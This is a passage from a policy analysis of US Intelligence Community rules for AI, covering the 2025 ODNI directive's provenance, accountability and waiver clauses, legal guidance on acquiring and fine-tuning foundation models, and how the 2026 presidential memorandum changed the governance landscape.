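They then document the data's provenance. The U.S. Intelligence Community wants these records to cover where the data came from, who may share them, what rules apply to all or part of the set, and which version of a model used which data. Section D.4.d of the directive requires agencies to track the provenance of AI throughout its life. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the related law, section 3334m of Title 50.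 Besides the rules on third-party products, the law requires minimum standards for documenting training data that are imputed (estimates fill gaps), augmented (for example, with altered copies of real examples) or synthetic (generated by a program). It also calls for guidance on models that an agency buys already trained and then modifies.

Section D.3.g of the directive is broader. It requires minimum standards for documenting training data in general, but the only kinds those standards must cover are the same three. To find one American's record, an agency most needs good documentation of its real data, so a standard that covered only those three kinds would not help much.

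Under D.4.d, agencies must also enter each model in a central registry once the chief AI officer has designated one. Staff across the community should be able to search it, with separate registries for entries too sensitive to share. If the American's record had come from a dataset that three agencies used, investigators could use the registry to find all three models, but only if its entries listed datasets. The directive leaves the contents of an entry to the chief AI officer.

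Section D.6.b requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it. Section D.7.b requires agencies to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Handling rules should also carry over, so that a restriction on a source document still applies to an AI-written summary of it.

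The directive is stricter about classified data that a model might retain. Under D.7.a, each agency's chief AI officer decides whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified material it has been exposed to. If it could, its output takes the highest classification found in that material, unless existing guidance justifies another marking. One top-secret document among a million secret ones could therefore make every answer top secret by default. This is a sensible response to the problem Beieler described, because it assumes that the model retains the material. The directive has no equivalent default for US person information.

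### What analysts, overseers and the public can see

The Framework has staff prepare for a customer who asks, "How do you know this?" Nand Mulchandani of the CIA told Bajak that analysts had to be able to identify their sources "with absolute certainty". A language model answering from its weights cannot do that. A system that retrieves documents and then summarises them can at least show which ones it used, so the analyst can check the summary against them.

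Overseers, such as agency lawyers, inspectors general and civil liberties officers, need a model's history more than the source of a single answer. They should be able to see what data went into the model and under what authority, which version was in use, and what the agency did about complaints. ODNI's civil liberties officer must also report on AI oversight to the director of national intelligence at least once a year, but section D.3.f does not require the report to be published.

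In the Principles, the U.S. Intelligence Community promises the public only "appropriate transparency". Agencies can publish their rules, the general purposes for which they use AI and perhaps the number of complaints, but not a training set of intercepted messages or a description detailed enough to reveal their targets and sources.

Secrecy also normally prevents an agency from telling the American in the example that her record was in a model, since this could reveal how the agency got the record. Tiwary and colleagues argue that a provider must give people evidence that it has deleted their data. A person who does not know that an agency holds her data cannot request deletion or judge the evidence, so an overseer has to do both for her. Poor record-keeping would therefore do more harm at an agency than at a company whose customers can complain.

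### When getting a model counts as collecting data

Buying a foundation model raises a legal problem. Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, allows agencies to collect, keep and share US person information only under guidelines approved by the attorney general. Commercial models are trained on huge quantities of such information. If buying one meant "collecting" everything in its training data, an agency would take on duties for millions of Americans' records that it could not see.

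Government lawyers addressed this in late 2024, after Beieler had left. Their guidance, *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models* (Intelligence Community, 2024), treats a model as acquired if an agency hosts it or uses it on terms different from the public's. Acquiring a model does not by itself generally count as collecting its training data. Whether it does depends on the facts, especially whether the agency has the ability, authority and intention to access the data in their original form, including by reverse engineering.

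Information in a model's output can still count as collected. If an analyst's prompt returns an American's address that the agency did not already hold, and the analyst copies, saves, supplements or uses it, the lawyers presume that the agency has collected it. The usual limits on keeping and sharing US person information then apply. If the agency already held the address, it has normally collected nothing new, but the limits that already applied to the address remain. The lawyers also recommend that agencies look for ways to mark US person information so that staff can trace it to the model and activity that produced it.

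An agency that fine-tunes a model on information covered by the guidelines must follow the rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing that information. The same rules apply to augmentation, the Intelligence Community's term for connecting a model to a database without changing its weights. The agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI before fine-tuning or augmenting a model with information obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs electronic surveillance inside the United States.

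### Feldman's critique

In *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), Tal Feldman accepts the rule on acquisition. He argues that an agency does not hold a collection of documents in any useful sense if it cannot see a vendor's training data. He objects to the rule on fine-tuning because it applies duties designed for databases to systems that do not store records.

Feldman, a law student at Yale, uses the Defense Department's guidelines to show the difficulty. The guidelines generally let an agency keep unevaluated US person information for five years. If one document used to fine-tune a model reaches its deletion date, the agency might have to discard the whole model. The rules on sharing might require everyone who uses the model to have permission to see all the documents it was trained on. The rules on searches require a narrow purpose and a written justification, but a prompt does not search the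 training data the way a database query does.

He expects cautious agency lawyers to avoid these problems by ruling out fine-tuning. Agencies would then either depend on vendors' models that they cannot properly inspect or adapt, or attach databases to those models, an approach that can be slower and less capable. Feldman proposes two reforms. One is a safe harbour for models that demonstrably do not memorise, have been tested without yielding private data, and filter their outputs. The other is to rewrite the attorney general's guidelines to distinguish storing a document from learning from it. The lawyers had promised to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no published revision.

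His objection to the search rules is persuasive. If an analyst asks a fine-tuned model to shorten a paragraph, it makes little sense to treat the request as a search through thousands of intercepted messages. A request for all the model's information about a named American is much more like a search. The guidance already suggests that agencies consider documenting prompts designed to return US person information, and a rule limited to those prompts would fit the technology better.

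The retention rule is easier to defend. Without it, an agency could fine-tune a model on messages the day before their deletion date and keep using what the model had learned from them. An agency may not have to give up the model to comply, because it can repeat the fine-tuning without the expired messages. It would have to do so regularly as more messages reached the limit, which is a real burden but one it can plan for. Feldman also overstates the effect when he concludes that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally". The rule applies only to covered information, and he himself cites Defense Llama, a model that Scale AI fine-tuned on military doctrine and other guides and that is already in use on classified networks.

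Feldman's safe harbour also faces Beieler's problem. Tests that fail to extract a record cannot prove that a model has not memorised it, just as they cannot prove that a model has forgotten it. Differential privacy, which Feldman lists among his safeguards, would give an agency a mathematical limit on how much a person's records could affect the model, provided that it counted all of those records together. Restricting the safe harbour to models with such a limit would make it narrower than Feldman wants, but would give overseers a much better reason to trust it.

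## Who answers for a model: the 2025 directive and what became of it

Beieler described the directive to The Washington Times in August 2024, while ODNI was still drafting it. He said it would direct the agencies to have "robust tests and evaluation procedures", "robust documentation" and standards for civil liberties and privacy. He thought these were good practices "regardless of [the] political landscape". The reporter also paraphrased him as saying that the drafters intended the rules to last no matter who ran the government the next year.

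Avril Haines signed the ODNI directive on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. It includes all three of Beieler's items and a strong commitment to using more AI. Section D.1 requires the agencies to govern AI in order to "accelerate and increase its adoption". That commitment probably gave the new administration less reason to revoke the directive.

### Making the Framework compulsory

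Section D.3.d requires each agency to have safeguards for privacy and civil liberties. At a minimum, these must include "adherence to IC guidance on AI ethics", and the clause gives the Principles and the Framework as examples. Agencies must therefore adhere to a text that its drafters described as "not a checklist".

Where the Framework poses an open question, an agency can comply by answering it honestly, recording the answer and acting on it. Suppose two agencies use similar models to flag foreign phone numbers for analysts to examine. The Framework lets each agency decide how often to check its model for drift, and one chooses every week while the other chooses every two years. An auditor could fault the first agency if it skipped its weekly checks. To fault the second for checking too rarely, the auditor would have to argue that two years was too long for such a sensitive model, and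 the Framework sets no maximum interval to support that argument. The few firm requirements, such as testing a model for accuracy before deploying it, are much easier to check because the auditor only has to establish whether the agency met them.

US environmental law works in a similar way. A federal agency must study the effects of a project before approving it, but it does not have to choose the least harmful option. Outsiders can read the study and sue if it is poor. An intelligence agency's answers, however, will often be classified, so officials inside the government have to check them.

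D.3.d also covers "successor documents", so if ODNI replaced the Framework with weaker guidance, the weaker text would become the minimum without any change to the directive. In March 2026 ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up the adoption of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). These would not automatically replace the ethics guidance, but new documents could easily change what "adherence" means.

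### From approval to misuse reports

Under the 2025 directive, an agency that wants to use a model to translate intercepted text messages, for example, must first approve the model for that use. Its chief AI officer must be consulted during the security accreditation if compliance requires it. If staff use a free public tool unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else, ODNI exempts it from everything in the directive except the risk-management rules in section D.5.b.

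Now suppose an analyst relies on a bad translation and reports that a group is planning an attack, when its members had written that they were not. Several people share responsibility:

- The analyst answers for the report, because section D.6.a keeps staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis based on AI.
- The agency's chief AI officer oversees the model until the agency removes it from use.
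- The head of the agency has to make sure that there is a process for approving models.
- The community's chief AI officer answers for putting the directive as a whole into practice.

Section D.4.b requires a process for identifying who is accountable for an inaccurate output, but it does not require the agency to name one person for each model in advance. If no one is named, the blame may well fall on the analyst, who was closest to the error but may have had no say in choosing the model. The community's chief AI officer could fix this by requiring the model registry to list an owner for every entry.

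Section D.6.b requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" a model's recommendations or findings when appropriate. To do that well, they need to understand its failure modes, as Beieler recommended in April 2024, according to ClearanceJobs. Knowing only that the translation model is 95% accurate gives an analyst no particular reason to doubt a fluent sentence, but one who knows that it drops "not" from slang will check the original message before reporting an attack. Agency heads must ensure that staff have the AI skills their jobs require, but a general course would not reveal this fault, so whoever tested the model has to pass the results on to the people who use it.

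An analyst who spots the missing word can report it. Agencies must have procedures for responding to complaints, including anonymous ones when appropriate, and must tell users how to raise concerns about privacy or bias. If an agency plans a fix that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, it must give the community's chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice.

Section D.4.c requires each agency to audit its AI periodically for performance and for compliance with the relevant guidance, which should catch problems that nobody reports. The agency chooses the interval and carries out the audit, and its own staff must be able to review and verify the results.

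Misuse, such as an employee running a former partner's messages through the model, is a separate matter from a faulty translation. Reports of misuse go to the agency's chief AI officer and its oversight offices, and to the community's chief AI officer "as appropriate". The directive does not define misuse. That hardly matters in the employee's case, but it could matter a great deal if a manager ordered a doubtful use and considered it legitimate.

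### Waivers

Section D.5.b of ODNI's directive told the community's chief AI officer to set up a common system for managing risk. The system had to include at least the restrictions and minimum practices in National Security Memorandum 25 and its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), or the 2024 risk framework. The Biden administration issued both documents in October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, the 2024 risk framework prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact". It also set minimum standards for assessing risks and required agencies to monitor high-impact AI.

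An agency may waive the minimum practices itself, but it must normally report each waiver within three days of issuing or renewing it to the community's chief AI officer, who makes the report available to ODNI's civil liberties officer. Agencies also keep an inventory of their waivers. The waiver clause does not mention the prohibitions.

There is a good case for some flexibility. If hostage-takers speak a dialect for which the agency has only a partly tested translation model, a full risk assessment could take too long to help the hostages. An agency that knows the dialect, the model and the danger can make a better decision than an outside office, and the three-day rule at least ensures that someone outside the agency learns of it.

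The objection is that the agency is judging its own case. The directive lists no grounds for a waiver, sets no maximum length, and does not expressly allow either of the two ODNI officers to cancel one. An urgent operation may be over by the time they learn of the waiver, and a less urgent one may continue for months. If a waiver lapsed after 30 days unless someone outside the agency renewed it, the agency would keep most of the flexibility and much of the danger would be removed.

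Outside critics have raised the wider problem of who enforces such rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, argued with Nguyen in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that holding people accountable for AI works only if those enforcing the rules respect institutional checks and balances. They were writing about a memorandum Trump issued in June 2026, but the point applies equally to an agency that grants its own waivers. The independent assessors that Heidy Khlaaf has called for at the Pentagon would address the same weakness.

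Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, has argued that his office's lack of law-enforcement powers has held back oversight. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would give the office those powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). They would help an inspector pursue misconduct, but not judge whether a particular waiver was reasonable.

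### What the amendment removed

After Trump took office, ODNI made what it called "technical amendments" to the directive to reflect three executive orders he had signed on his first day. The version Haines signed had required the intelligence community's chief of diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility to ensure that the agencies' AI complied with laws and policy on non-discrimination and accessibility, and to help deal with unintended bias. The amendments deleted both tasks and every other mention of the office.

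The amended text keeps the ban on "unlawful discriminatory bias" and the statement that reducing unintended bias is critical to adopting AI. The civil liberties and data officers still have to work on reducing that bias, but nobody is assigned to check accessibility, such as whether a blind analyst can use a new tool. The clauses on ethics guidance, approval, audits and waivers did not change. The text also still refers to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which one of those three orders had revoked.

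### What is still in force

| Document or post | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Principles and the Framework | Still online under new names, and compulsory through the directive |
| The 2025 directive | Apparently in force, but subject to review |
| National Security Memorandum 25 | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 |
| The 2024 risk framework | Almost certainly rescinded with it, though still online under a new name |
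| A replacement policy on governing AI | Due by 3 September 2026, with no public text so far |
| Chief AI officer of the intelligence community | Allison Curran |

An archived version of ODNI's website lists the directive under *Intelligence Community Directives*. A notice there says policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction". The archive's leadership page shows William Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, so the site probably dates from the months before Jay Clayton took over on 3 August 2026. ODNI does not seem to have announced a repeal since.

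In the June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the 2024 risk framework, but "associated guidance" very likely includes it, because the framework was a companion document that fulfilled requirements of National Security Memorandum 25.

The directive probably survives. ODNI issued it under the National Security Act, a 2022 intelligence law and Executive Order 12333, and the new memorandum repeals none of them. Section 3(e) also directs intelligence agencies to update their existing policies, which would make little sense if the memorandum had already abolished them. The directive could still arguably count as "associated guidance" too, since its stated aims include advancing the old memorandum's goals.

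But since the rescission, the minimum practices in D.5.b of the directive come from two documents that no longer have force, so agencies don't need a waiver to skip them. Curran, the community's chief AI officer, can add restrictions and minimum practices under the same section. She could therefore restore the old practices as far as the new policy allows, though there is no public sign that she has.

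In July 2026, Federal News Network wrote of the community-wide chief AI officer post that it was "unclear whether anyone is fulfilling that role". ODNI's current website, which dates from September 2026 or later because it lists an official sworn in that month, names Curran as chief AI officer and chair of the council that Beieler once led. She is also director of science and technology, as he was, and deputy director for policy and capabilities. The House bill would establish the community-wide post in law. Congress did the same for the agencies' own chief AI officers in December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025).

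### Two readings of the 2026 memorandum

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls National Security Memorandum 25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum still requires AI to be reliable and controllable. It also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the rules.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, thinks this is far too vague. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objects that the memorandum removed concrete safeguards without providing a framework to replace them. EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because privacy protections also cover other US persons. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings, according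 to TNW's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

Others see less of a break. Horowitz found more continuity than change in the policy, though he doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argued in the same publication that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He wants Congress to write the memorandum's main protections into law. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, even reads the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution.

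EPIC's criticism is strongest on the immediate effect, because the memorandum cancelled the old rules at once and the public still cannot see any replacement. The administration had not abandoned the idea of detailed rules, since the memorandum ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. The memorandum also generally requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Any exception can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it personally to two of the president's advisers. By contrast, the 2025 directive sets no comparable limit on waiving a safety practice.

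### New leaders and a new name

John Ratcliffe, who approved the Principles in 2020, now wants the CIA to take "smart risks" with AI, as DiMolfetta reported. He has also reorganised the CIA's technology and buying offices, partly to simplify commercial purchases, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). This is consistent with what he signed, since under the Framework agencies weigh risks against benefits rather than avoid all risk. But the emphasis has changed, and staff may find it harder to rate a system's risk as high when their director is calling for aggressive adoption.

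In October 2026 Clayton also took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), and he now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. He could use that position to get the missing governance policy finished. But he also has less time for the intelligence agencies, and his White House job may make him reluctant to slow them down.

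On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition and exempted old rules, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even so, the Framework now appears online as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community". The 2024 risk framework is listed beside it, also renamed, so being listed is weak evidence that a document is in force.

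### How well the rules have lasted

In the quoted remark, Beieler said the practices were worth having under any government, which events could hardly disprove. His paraphrased claim, that the rules should survive a change of government, has held up fairly well. The directive survived the change of president with its main duties intact, and the council and the post of chief AI officer still exist.

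Of Beieler's three items, testing has fared best, because Congress has since ordered common standards and Trump's memorandum calls for standardised methods. Documentation remains in the directive and in older law, but the memorandum does not mention it. Civil liberties and privacy have lost the most, because the specific prohibitions and minimum practices of 2024 are gone and only the general commitments remain. Privacy protection now depends more on the directive's own clauses, which ODNI can rewrite without asking Congress.
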